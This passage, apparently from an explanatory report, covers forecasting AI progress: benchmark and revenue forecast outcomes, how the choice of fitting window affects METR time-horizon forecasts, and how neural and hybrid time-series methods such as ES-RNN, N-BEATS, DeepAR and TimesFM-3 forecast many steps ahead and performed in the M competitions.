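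Forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute in both two-step comparisons, and slightly less accurate in the direct one. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release dates reflect improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute.

These rankings are based on very little data. Each group contained nine or ten models, and only those at the frontier counted toward the errors in the table. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about accuracy a year or more ahead. The difference between 9.5 and 8.2 could easily be chance. None of the six methods was a forecast of no change, which would have shown how much of the accuracy came from the trend.

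### Forecasts for 2025 and their outcomes

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026 on three harder benchmarks. This is a better test because nobody knew the answers yet. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity contests, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. They based the forecasts on Elo ratings because these were available for nearly all frontier models.

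The first two benchmarks each had separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. Elicitation is the effort developers put into getting good results from a model through better tools and prompts. The weak-elicitation forecasts, based on 17 models with a simple set of tools, were 54% and 55%. The strong-elicitation forecasts also used the best public results and were 87% and 66%.

At about the same time, 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI later graded the forecasts. The outcomes are the best scores reported, so the table compares them with the strong-elicitation forecasts where they exist.

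| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Trend forecast | Median survey forecast | Outcome at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% with o3) | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The trend forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey's median forecasts missed in the same directions, by 7 and 20 points. On Cybench, both were still much better than assuming no change, which would have missed by 47 points. On SWE-bench Verified, they were only slightly better, since repeating the 72% that OpenAI's o3 had already reached would have missed by 9 points.

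Epoch AI suggests that some survey participants underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extrapolate the past trend. This seems to be only a small part of the explanation, since the trend forecast was just 4 points higher than the survey's median. Pimpale and colleagues had little data on strong elicitation for Cybench, because developers had put less effort into it than into SWE-bench Verified. They also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from reasoning models.

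The trend forecast for RE-Bench was much too low, partly because it used results from models with little elicitation. Its central estimate for when models would match the human expert was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score had passed that level by the end of 2025, near the early end of the interval. That score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, so it is not fully comparable with earlier scores.

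The survey participants forecast revenue less accurately than benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the December figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, so both the starting figure and the expected growth rate were too low.

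*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. When the group graded its quantitative forecasts as of the end of 2025, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Part of the shortfall again came from the starting level. Before METR published a study of the question, the group had overestimated how much AI tools were helping developers in early 2025.

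All of these outcomes come from one year, and the same AI models often set the records on several benchmarks. A strong or weak year for AI would push most of the errors in the same direction, so the results are closer to one test of the trend than to five or six.

### When the slope changes

A log-linear forecast can remain useful after large shocks if the growth rate stays the same. A change in the growth rate does more damage because the error grows for as long as the forecaster uses the old slope. Some of Farmer and Lafond's cost series contain such changes, and the hindcast errors include their effect, but only as part of an average over 53 technologies. A forecaster who follows a single AI series may encounter one large change and have no other series to average out the error.

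The slope of the ECI trend has probably changed. Epoch AI's rates of 14 points per year with reasoning models and 6 without them describe two kinds of model, so their ratio of 2.3 may differ from the change in the frontier's slope. Ho and colleagues estimated that change directly by fitting two joined straight lines to their capability scores and estimating from the data where they meet. The lines met in April 2024, and the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a ratio of 1.95.

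A forecaster in 2024 could not have been sure that the trend had accelerated. Ho and colleagues counted an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, so by their own rule the estimated 1.95-fold increase fell just short. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. When the simulated slope did double, the method usually detected it within two or three months. It can therefore give an early warning, but many of its warnings will be false. The estimated date of the acceleration is also about five months before the first reasoning models, which makes it less certain that they caused the whole change.

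Missing a change like this causes only a small error at first. A forecaster who kept the old slope would have been 0.34 units too low after one year, which helps explain why Ho and colleagues' September 2024 forecast missed by only a little. After three years the error would be about 1 unit, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Growth in AI hardware, by contrast, has slowed. Epoch AI's dashboard reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two years would have produced a forecast of 36-fold growth, compared with about sixfold growth at the later rate.

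Training compute looks steadier. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate of 5 times per year since 2020, though estimates have not always agreed. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues in which the compute for large training runs doubled about every nine months, or grew 2.5 times per year. Over four years, the two rates give 625-fold and 40-fold growth. Some of this gap comes from the 2022 study's different selection of models rather than from a change in the trend.

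### How the fitting window changes a two-year forecast

When a slope may have changed, the forecaster must decide how much old data to keep. Keeping more data averages out more noise but can mix an outdated growth rate with the current one. A shorter window adapts faster, but the estimate then depends on very few observations.

The table applies the doubling times for three windows from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) to the same starting point. That point is METR's estimate of a 320-minute time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025.

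| Start of fitting window | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Forecast for November 2027 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | 295-fold |

Depending on the window, the two-year forecast ranges from less than two working weeks to about nine months of full-time work. All three forecasts assume exponential growth and start from the same measurement, so they differ only in slope.

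Each published interval is calculated for a fixed fitting window, so it does not include the uncertainty from choosing that window. METR's interval is 162 to 223 days for the fit from 2019 and 107 to 161 days for the fit from 2023, and the two do not overlap.

The choice of fitting period can carry over into later work unnoticed. Tadepalli used the fit from 2023 in his model of self-accelerating AI research because it better matches the period when researchers have used frontier AI in their own work. He varied the growth rate only within METR's range for that period. The rate from the 2019 fit lies outside that range, so none of his simulations included a return to the long-run trend. This probably matters little for his results, because the growth of the time horizon had almost no effect on how often the simulations produced an explosion.

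Adding new models has changed the fits much less than moving the start date. A later METR fit, which Poleg charts with data up to April 2026, has doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The gap between these doubling times is almost as large as before.

Farmer and Lafond advise using the longest window, which would favor the 2019 fit. But this depends on the drift staying roughly constant, as it seems to have done for most of the technologies they studied. Forecasts from the past two years allow a rough check of this for the time horizon.

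### Checking the time-horizon forecasts

METR first published its trend in March 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current tasks. Extending that horizon for nine months at the published rate gives about 2 hours and 25 minutes for November 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, was 5 hours and 20 minutes, and the lower end of its interval, 2 hours and 50 minutes, was also above the extrapolated value.

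A shorter window would have done better. METR had noted in 2025 that the trend might have sped up in 2024, and Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of four months for that faster pace. Extrapolating at that pace gives a forecast of about 4 hours and 45 minutes, close to the estimate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, points out that the faster doubling time rested on only six data points, so there was good reason to be cautious about it at the time.

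The next year's results were closer to the 2023 fit. In November 2026, Faisal reported a horizon of about one working week, which is twice the forecast from the 2019 fit, near the 37 hours from the 2023 fit, and less than half the forecast from the 2024 fit. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models behind that figure, was out by mid-September, and growth measured to that date was somewhat faster than the 2023 fit implies. METR had also changed its tasks by then, so part of the increase since Claude Opus 4.5 may come from the new test.

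Forecasts from the longest window were too low in both years, and the forecast from the shortest window was too high in the second. Two years of results on one series cannot establish a general rule for choosing the window, but they suggest that the long-run rate is a poor default for this series, even though the equivalent choice worked best for technology costs.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct a trend from a single new result. After METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she replaced her median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 with a guess of over 100 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November suggests that her first forecast was too low and her revision too high, although she doubted that METR could measure horizons over 100 hours.

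The February estimate was too uncertain to show which slope was right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. For that date, the trends fitted to the three windows in the table predict horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours. All three predictions fall inside METR's very wide interval for the new model.

A slowdown is also possible. The forum post predicted that growth in the time horizon would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Growth from 5.3 hours to about 40 in a year is 7.5-fold, somewhat below the tenfold yearly growth in the post's title, but the measurements are too uncertain for that difference to confirm the prediction.

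The record of outcomes also has gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models, and as of mid-2026 it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If METR skips a model that would have set a new record, the measured frontier stays flat until the next model it tests, and a forecast that was right for that date looks too high.

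## How do neural and hybrid methods forecast many steps ahead?

A log-linear trend forecasts any number of steps ahead with one formula. A neural network is a flexible function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets them so that the function turns the recent values of a series into accurate forecasts of the values that followed. Because the network has no built-in formula that covers every horizon, its designers have to decide how it will forecast many steps ahead.

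### Recursive, direct and joint forecasting

The recursive strategy trains a model to forecast one step ahead and then applies it repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in as if it were data:

ŷ(*T*+1) = *f*(*y*(*T*), *y*(*T*−1), …)

ŷ(*T*+2) = *f*(ŷ(*T*+1), *y*(*T*), …)

Here *T* is the time of the last observation and ŷ is a forecast. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, point out that the inputs eventually contain no real data. For a model that takes four past values, this happens from the fifth step onward.

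Errors in early forecasts therefore carry over into later ones. According to *LeapTS* (2026), if each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error in its input by at most λ, the error after *P* steps is at most ε × (λ^*P* − 1)/(λ − 1). With λ at 1.2, the limit is 7.4ε after five steps and 26ε after ten. The formula assumes that λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the errors add up and the limit is *P* × ε. The random walk with drift is an example, since it can also run recursively and the forecast error caused by a wrong drift grows in proportion to the horizon.

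A small error in a recursive model's growth estimate can become large over several steps. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of compute rises by 0.70 every year, but the model predicts that each rise will be 10% smaller than the one before. Its first forecast is too low by 0.07, or about 15% in compute. After five years it is too low by 0.92, or a factor of about eight.

Shorter time steps require a longer chain of forecasts to cover the same period. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) compares a daily model with a monthly one over a year. The daily model has more observations to learn from, but it feeds its forecasts back in as inputs over 365 steps instead of 12, so any bias in its parameters has more chances to compound.

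The direct strategy trains a separate model for each horizon:

ŷ(*T*+*h*) = *f*ₕ(*y*(*T*), *y*(*T*−1), …)

Each model in the direct strategy uses only real data as input, so errors do not accumulate. But distant horizons have fewer training examples. A series of seven yearly values contains six pairs of values one year apart and only two pairs five years apart. The separate models can also produce forecasts that are inconsistent with each other. Ben Taieb and colleagues warn that the direct strategy can turn a steady linear trend into a broken curve. On a frontier series, it could forecast a lower record for the fourth year than for the third, even though a record cannot fall.

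The joint strategy trains one model that outputs all the horizons at once:

[ŷ(*T*+1), …, ŷ(*T*+*H*)] = *F*(*y*(*T*), *y*(*T*−1), …)

Forecasting all horizons jointly avoids feeding forecasts back in, and one set of weights can learn how the values at different horizons move together. It is somewhat less flexible, because every horizon has to share the same model structure. Ben Taieb and colleagues tested five strategies on 111 series from a forecasting competition and found those with joint outputs the most accurate. However, they used a local-learning method rather than a neural network, and the earlier studies they review had conflicting results about which strategy is best.

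Many recent models combine joint and recursive forecasting. Chronos-Bolt, a forecasting network described in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), predicts 64 steps jointly, appends them to its input and then predicts the next 64. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) proposes a model that takes the horizon as a continuous input, and treats the other strategies as special cases. A continuous horizon could suit AI data, since developers release AI models at irregular intervals.

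The common rule of thumb that recursive forecasts have more bias (systematic error) and direct forecasts have more variance (error from having limited training data) does not always hold, as Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*. They prove that for a linear model with two past values as inputs, any direct two-step rule is equivalent to some one-step rule applied twice, so recursion adds no bias. With nonlinear models, applying a function twice can produce more complex curves than applying a function of the same size once. When they used very small neural networks to forecast measurements from an electricity transformer two steps ahead, the recursive version had lower errors, but its results varied more between training runs.

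In simulations by Green and colleagues, recursion did better when most of the noise came from shocks to the process itself, and direct forecasting did better when most of it came from measurement error. By that rule, recursion would suit training compute, whose shocks probably accumulate, and direct forecasting would suit METR's time horizons, which are hard to measure. But they studied processes that fluctuate around a fixed level, and a growing series might behave differently.

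### Why neural networks learn from many series

All of these strategies need training examples, and one short series provides very few. Statistical methods can work with so few because they have few parameters. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara, 2019) gives the short length of individual series as one likely reason neural networks used to forecast poorly. A modest recurrent layer with a 30-number memory needs 3,600 weights just to connect that memory to its next state, which is more than seven yearly observations can determine.

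The usual solution is a global model, which learns one set of weights from thousands of series. During training, the model can forecast from every position of a window moved along a series, so each series provides many examples. The model can then forecast a short series using patterns it learned from the others.

A global model can also treat different series too much alike. *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018) reports that networks trained across many series tend to "average their responses too much". Smyl designed a hybrid forecaster to correct this by giving each series some parameters of its own.

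### ES-RNN step by step

Smyl's method, ES-RNN, combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network. It won M4, a 2018 competition with 100,000 series. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of a series as a weighted average of past values, with the most recent ones counting most. The Holt-Winters version adds a seasonal pattern and a trend. In the form that Redd, Khin and Marini (2019), in *Fast ES-RNN*, write out, the forecast *h* steps ahead is

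level × (trend factor)^*h* × seasonal factor

With a trend factor of 5, this formula alone would continue fivefold yearly growth. Smyl replaced the trend factor with the network, arguing that real trends are often nonlinear.

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the following calculation:

1. **Smooth the series.** For data with one seasonal cycle of *K* periods, the level *l* and seasonal factor *s* follow

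   *l*(*t*) = α × *y*(*t*)/*s*(*t*) + (1 − α) × *l*(*t*−1)

   *s*(*t*+*K*) = β × *y*(*t*)/*l*(*t*) + (1 − β) × *s*(*t*)

   The coefficients α and β lie between 0 and 1, and each series has its own. Yearly data have no seasons, so only *l*(*t*) = α × *y*(*t*) + (1 − α) × *l*(*t*−1) remains.
2. **Rescale the recent values.** Divide every value in the input window by the last level in that window, and by its seasonal factor if there is one.
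3. **Take logarithms.** This keeps extreme values from dominating the training.
4. **Run the shared network.** Its input **x** is the window of rescaled logarithms, together with a label for the kind of data, such as finance or industry. It outputs one number for each horizon.
5. **Reverse the scaling.** The forecasts are

   ŷ(*t*+1), …, ŷ(*t*+*H*) = exp(NN(**x**)) × *l*(*t*)

   where NN(**x**) is the list of outputs. For seasonal data, each forecast is also multiplied by its seasonal factor.

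The rescaling makes series of very different sizes comparable without hiding how fast they grow. Smyl explains that stretching each series to run from 0 to 1 would not work, because a series that rises from 100 to 110 would look much like one that rises from 100 to 200, and future values could fall outside the range.

The network in step 4 processes the windows in time order and keeps a running summary of earlier ones. For yearly data, this summary has 30 numbers in each of two layers. One layer takes its summary from the previous year, while the other uses a weighted average of summaries from up to six years back. A final layer turns the result into six outputs, one for each year of the forecast, so ES-RNN uses the joint strategy.

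A yearly series with the values 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 illustrates these steps. The example uses an α of 0.8, a first level equal to the first value, and an input window of four years. The fourth level is 104.2, so the last level is 0.8 × 625 + 0.2 × 104.2, or 520.8.

| Year | Value | Level | Value ÷ last level | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.0096 | −4.65 |
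| 2 | 25 | 20.8 | 0.048 | −3.04 |
| 3 | 125 | 104.2 | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| 4 | 625 | 520.8 | 1.20 | 0.18 |

The four logarithms lie on a straight line that rises by 1.61 per year, which is the natural logarithm of 5. To continue the line, the network has to output 1.79, 3.40, 5.01, 6.62, 8.23 and 9.84. Reversing the scaling turns the first output into exp(1.79) × 520.8, or about 3,125, which is five times 625, and the sixth into about 9.8 million.

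If the network instead output six zeros, ES-RNN would forecast 520.8 for every year, which is below the latest value. All of the growth in the forecast therefore comes from the network, because the smoothing part does not extend the trend into the future. *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, says that the smoothing part handles broad trends such as exponential ones, but this is true only of the scaling, since the level rises with the series.

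Training adjusts each series' coefficients and the shared weights together to reduce forecast errors. The coefficient α controls how far an unusual year moves the starting level. When α is 1, the level is the latest value, as in a random walk, and lowering α averages over more years. Smyl also averaged the forecasts of many trained networks. For yearly data, he trained five at a time on different subsets of the series and, for each series, averaged the four that had performed best on it.

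Because α is learned during training, a forecaster would normally add the AI series to the training collection. M4's yearly data contains 23,000 series, according to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (Cawood and van Zyl, 2022). Ten AI series would make up less than 0.05% of a collection that size and would have almost no influence on the shared weights.

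Taking logarithms of compute before running ES-RNN would also make the forecast depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In base-10 logarithms, a rise from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations becomes a rise from 26.0 to 26.7, which looks like growth of less than 3% after ES-RNN divides by the level. If the forecaster counts compute in units of 10²⁰ operations, the same rise is from 6.0 to 6.7, or 12%. Running ES-RNN on raw compute avoids this problem because the method takes logarithms after the division.

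### N-BEATS

N-BEATS has no exponential smoothing. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, designed it partly to show that a neural network could forecast well without a statistical model attached. It consists of a long chain of blocks. Each block contains four ordinary network layers and produces two outputs, a forecast of all future steps and a "backcast", which is the block's reconstruction of its own input. The next block receives only what the backcast failed to explain:

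input to the next block = input to this block − backcast

The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts. For example, if an early block captures the main trend, later blocks can model the smaller movements around it.

In the generic version, training determines what shapes the blocks can draw. In the interpretable version, some blocks can only draw a polynomial, which makes their output a smooth trend:

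trend forecast = θ₀ + θ₁*t* + θ₂*t*² + … + θ*ₚt*ᵖ

Here *t* runs from 0 at the first forecast step to (*H* − 1)/*H* at the last, and the highest power *p* is usually 2 or 3. The block computes the coefficients θ from its input. Other blocks compute coefficients for repeating seasonal waves in the same way.

A low-degree polynomial fits logged data much better than raw data. After the values 1 to 625, the base-10 logarithms for the next six years should be about 3.5, 4.2, 4.9, 5.6, 6.3 and 7.0. The block can produce these exactly if θ₀ is 3.5, θ₁ is 4.2 and the other coefficients are zero. On the raw scale, the forecast has to rise from 3,125 to 9.8 million, and no quadratic or cubic follows that curve closely.

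With a polynomial basis, the block can output either a straight line or a curve that flattens. The shape depends on the block's weights, which are learned from the training series.

N-BEATS also needs a fairly long history. Oreshkin and colleagues used input windows two to seven times as long as the forecast horizon, so a six-year forecast would need at least 12 yearly observations. But Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models begins only in 2020. Monthly or quarterly data would fill the window, though the record would still cover the same few years. As published, N-BEATS gives only point forecasts, each the median of the forecasts from 180 trained networks.

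### DeepAR: sampling one step at a time

Salinas and colleagues at Amazon developed DeepAR, a global model that uses a recurrent network to forecast a whole probability distribution recursively. At each step, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next value, such as a mean and a standard deviation. The program draws a random value from that distribution, feeds it back into the network and repeats until the last horizon, producing one possible future path. After several hundred such paths, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sampled values at each horizon form a 90% prediction interval.

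Sampling lets shocks accumulate, as in a random walk. Suppose DeepAR has learned that the logarithm of compute rises by an average of 0.70 per year with a standard deviation of 0.35, as in the earlier worked example. After five years, the standard deviation of the sampled values is 0.35 × √5, or 0.78, and the 90% interval extends about 1.29 powers of ten on either side of the median. The Farmer-Lafond formula gave 2.14 because it also includes the uncertainty from having only six past steps.

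DeepAR's interval would include that uncertainty only if the network had learned to widen its distributions for short histories and to revise its growth rate after each sampled value. A network trained mostly on long, stable series may not learn this.

In training, the network receives the actual previous value at each step, but in forecasting it receives its own samples. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this kind of feedback generally makes errors accumulate. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues designed a related network that outputs its forecasts without feeding them back in.

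### The pinball loss and the Temporal Fusion Transformer

A network can also output quantiles directly. The 90% quantile, or 90th percentile, is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. Training a network to predict quantiles requires a penalty that is smallest when the prediction is the right quantile. The pinball loss does this. For an outcome *y*, a predicted quantile *q* and a target probability τ, it is

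τ × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*

(1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9. The loss is 0.9 for an outcome one unit above the prediction and 0.1 for an outcome one unit below. Raising the prediction slightly therefore lowers the loss by 0.9 per unit if the outcome is above it and adds 0.1 per unit if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when outcomes are nine times as likely to be below the prediction as above it, which is true at the 90th percentile. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best prediction is the median.

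Smyl used the same loss for his point forecasts. In backtests, his models tended to forecast too high, so he set τ between 0.45 and 0.49 for most kinds of data but kept 0.50 for yearly series. For 95% intervals, he trained separate networks that output both ends at once. These networks minimized M4's interval score, which penalizes wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, by Lim and colleagues, forecasts all horizons at once. A recurrent network first processes local patterns, and then an attention layer computes how much weight to give each earlier time step. Other parts of the network select the most useful inputs, which can include fixed facts about the series and quantities already known for future dates. The last layer outputs several quantiles for each horizon, typically the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and training minimizes their combined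 pinball loss.

This network has no sampling step through which shocks accumulate, so it has to learn from the training series how much wider the interval should be at each horizon. The pinball loss averages over all the training series, so an 80% interval can contain 80% of outcomes across thousands of slow-growing series and still be far too narrow for the few that grow quickly.

### TimesFM-3 and other pretrained forecasters

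A pretrained forecaster extends the global model. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains that developers train such a model on a large and diverse collection of series. The model then forecasts a new series from that series' history alone, without any change to the model's weights. Someone could then forecast an AI series without collecting thousands of related ones.

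Google released TimesFM-3 on August 31, 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that the model has 330 million parameters and that its training data contain more than a trillion time points. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists the data sources as a public collection of forecasting datasets, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series.

TimesFM-3 first normalizes its input. Ordinary normalization subtracts the mean of a series and divides by its standard deviation, which works badly for raw exponential data. In the yearly series 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, the next value on the trend is about 12 standard deviations above the mean of the first five, and the value six years ahead is about 41,000 standard deviations above it. In logarithms, these values are 2.1 and 5.7 standard deviations above the mean.

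Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) studied TimesFM-3 on simulated data in *Foundation or Formula* and report that the model also removes a straight line from strongly trending inputs. If the input is the logarithm of an exactly log-linear series, nothing is left after this step. Reversing the normalization adds the line back to the forecast, so most of the log-linear forecast could come from removing and restoring the line. The network would then only have to predict departures from it.

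After normalization, the program divides the series into patches of 32 consecutive points and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers the network can process. The tokens pass through 20 layers of two kinds. Temporal attention combines each patch with earlier patches of the same series, while variate attention combines different series at the same point in time. A forecaster could therefore supply training compute alongside a capability index. But unless future compute is known, the model has to forecast it too.

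Earlier versions of TimesFM forecast one patch at a time and fed each forecast back in as input, which Jain and Sen say caused errors to compound. TimesFM-3 uses the joint strategy: it adds placeholder tokens for the future and fills them all in a single pass. For each future step it outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile in steps of 10. The median is the point forecast.

Six years of quarterly data contain only 24 points, which is less than one patch. Ebrahim and colleagues explain that the program fills the empty places with zeros and marks them so that the network ignores them. The model still produces a forecast, but temporal attention has only one token of history to use, whereas in a long series it can compare many earlier patches.

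The widest interval the nine quantiles provide runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile and should contain 80% of outcomes. A forecaster who wants a 90% interval has to assume a shape for the tails. If the errors are normal, the 90% interval is 28% wider than the 80% interval. With the Student *t* distribution that the random-walk formula gives for six past steps, it is 37% wider.

This limit is a design choice. The network in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) outputs 99 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, so it can give a 98% interval. Its outer quantiles may be inaccurate, though, because few training outcomes fall that far out.

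### Where the forecast growth comes from

The table shows what each method would have to produce to continue fivefold yearly growth. For every method except ES-RNN, the data have already been converted to base-10 logarithms.

| Method | What it must produce | Source of the forecast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear trend | A rise of 0.70 every year | The slope of this series |
| ES-RNN | Outputs from 1.79 to 9.84 over six years, in natural logarithms | Shared weights applied to the recent window |
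| N-BEATS with polynomial trend | A straight line with no curvature | Weights that compute the coefficients from the window |
| DeepAR | A distribution centered 0.70 above the previous value at every step | Weights applied to real and then sampled values |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Medians that rise by 0.70 per year | Weights, the window and any known future inputs |
| TimesFM-3 | No departure from the line removed in normalization | The fitted line and the pretrained weights |

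All of these methods can estimate the recent growth rate from the data. The log-linear trend assumes that this rate will continue, while the neural methods learn from the training collection how long fast growth usually lasts. TimesFM-3 can apply the same kind of learning to departures from its fitted line.

Suppose the yearly rise in the logarithm typically halves after each year of very fast growth in the training series. A network that has learned this pattern will forecast the same slowdown for AI compute. After a yearly rise of 0.70, it will forecast growth by a factor of less than 5 over the next five years, while the log-linear trend forecasts a factor of 3,125. The network's forecast will be better if AI compute behaves like the training series, and much too low if it doesn't.

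Fast growth is also a problem because it requires much larger outputs from ES-RNN. The sixth output must be 9.84 for a series that grows fivefold each year, compared with about 0.69 for one that doubles in six years. If the training collection contains few series that grow so fast, training does little to determine what the network outputs in that range. A forecaster can test this by giving the network an artificial series that grows exactly fivefold each year and comparing its forecast with the straight line.

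## Did neural and hybrid methods beat simple ones in forecasting competitions?

In a forecasting competition, the organizers publish the early part of many series and withhold the last values until entrants submit their forecasts, so entrants can't tune their methods to the answers. The best-known contests are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has led since 1982. Their series come mostly from business, economics and demography, so the results show how neural and hybrid methods perform in general but are only indirect evidence about AI trends.

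### How the competitions score forecasts

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. For an outcome *y* and a forecast ŷ, it is

200% × |*y* − ŷ| / (|*y*| + |ŷ|)

averaged over all the forecasts. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, divides the average error by the average change between past observations. For seasonal data, it uses changes from the same season one cycle earlier.

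The overall weighted average (OWA) compares a method's sMAPE and MASE with those of Naive2, a forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for seasonality. It is calculated by dividing each measure by Naive2's value and averaging the two ratios. An OWA below 1 means the method did better than Naive2.

Suppose a yearly series runs 100, 120, 150, 170, 200, so its past changes average 25. The next two values are 230 and 270.

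| | Trend method | Naive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 220 and 240 | 200 and 200 |
| Average error | 20 | 50 |
| sMAPE | 8.1% | 21.9% |
| MASE | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The two ratios are 0.37 and 0.40, so the trend method's OWA is about 0.39. In a competition, the organizers average sMAPE and MASE over all series before calculating the ratios.

These measures work less well on raw data that grow very fast. sMAPE is 133% whether a forecast is five times too high or five times too low. But it can't exceed 200%, so it is almost the same for a forecast 100 times too low (196%) as for one 1,000 times too low (199.6%). MASE has no such limit. If the yearly values so far are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and growth continues at the same rate, a forecast that is 20% too low has a scaled error of 4 one year ahead and more than 12,000 six years ahead. An average over the six years would depend mostly on the last one.

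### Theta, damped trends and the early competitions

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that simple methods such as exponential smoothing were at least as accurate as more complex ones in the first M competition and in M3, which used 3,003 series. The complex methods included neural networks. Theta won M3. It combines a straight line fitted to the series with an exponential smoothing forecast. In Theta's standard form, the smoothing forecast is flat and the two parts have equal weight, so the combined forecast has half the line's slope.

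A damped trend also slows growth, but gradually, by multiplying each successive rise by a constant factor. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of training compute has been rising by 0.70 per year, and the damping factor is 0.9. The forecast rises are then 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and so on. Over six years, the damped trend forecasts about 900-fold growth, compared with about 16,000-fold for the undamped line. Theta applied to the same logarithms would forecast growth by a factor of about 2.2 per year instead of 5.

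Both methods therefore assume that growth will be slower than in the past. This assumption has often helped with economic data, where fast growth rarely lasts. But it would have made forecasts of training compute much too low after 2020, because compute growth did not slow.

### Neural networks on the M3 data

In 2018, Makridakis and two coauthors compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly M3 series, each with more than 80 observations. *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the results. For forecasts one month ahead, the best machine-learning method, a Bayesian neural network, beat only one statistical method, Naive2. Over 18 months, the best machine-learning method again beat only Naive2 on sMAPE, but on MASE it also beat two basic forms of exponential smoothing.

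The researchers had trained each of these machine-learning methods on one series at a time. For the 2022 study, Makridakis and colleagues trained neural networks across many series. They trained 50 networks for each of four designs, including DeepAR, and took the median of all 200 forecasts. The table gives sMAPE for M3's 645 yearly series, forecast six years ahead, and for the whole collection.

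| Method | Yearly series | All series |
|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 17.88 | 15.46 |
| Theta | 16.97 | 13.05 |
| Median of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 16.49 | 13.04 |
| Optimized version of Theta | 15.94 | 12.90 |
| N-BEATS, interpretable version | 15.84 | 12.43 |
| Median of 50 DeepAR networks | 15.42 | 12.71 |
| Median of 50 WaveNet networks | 18.36 | 13.96 |
| Median of all 200 networks | 15.29 | 12.27 |

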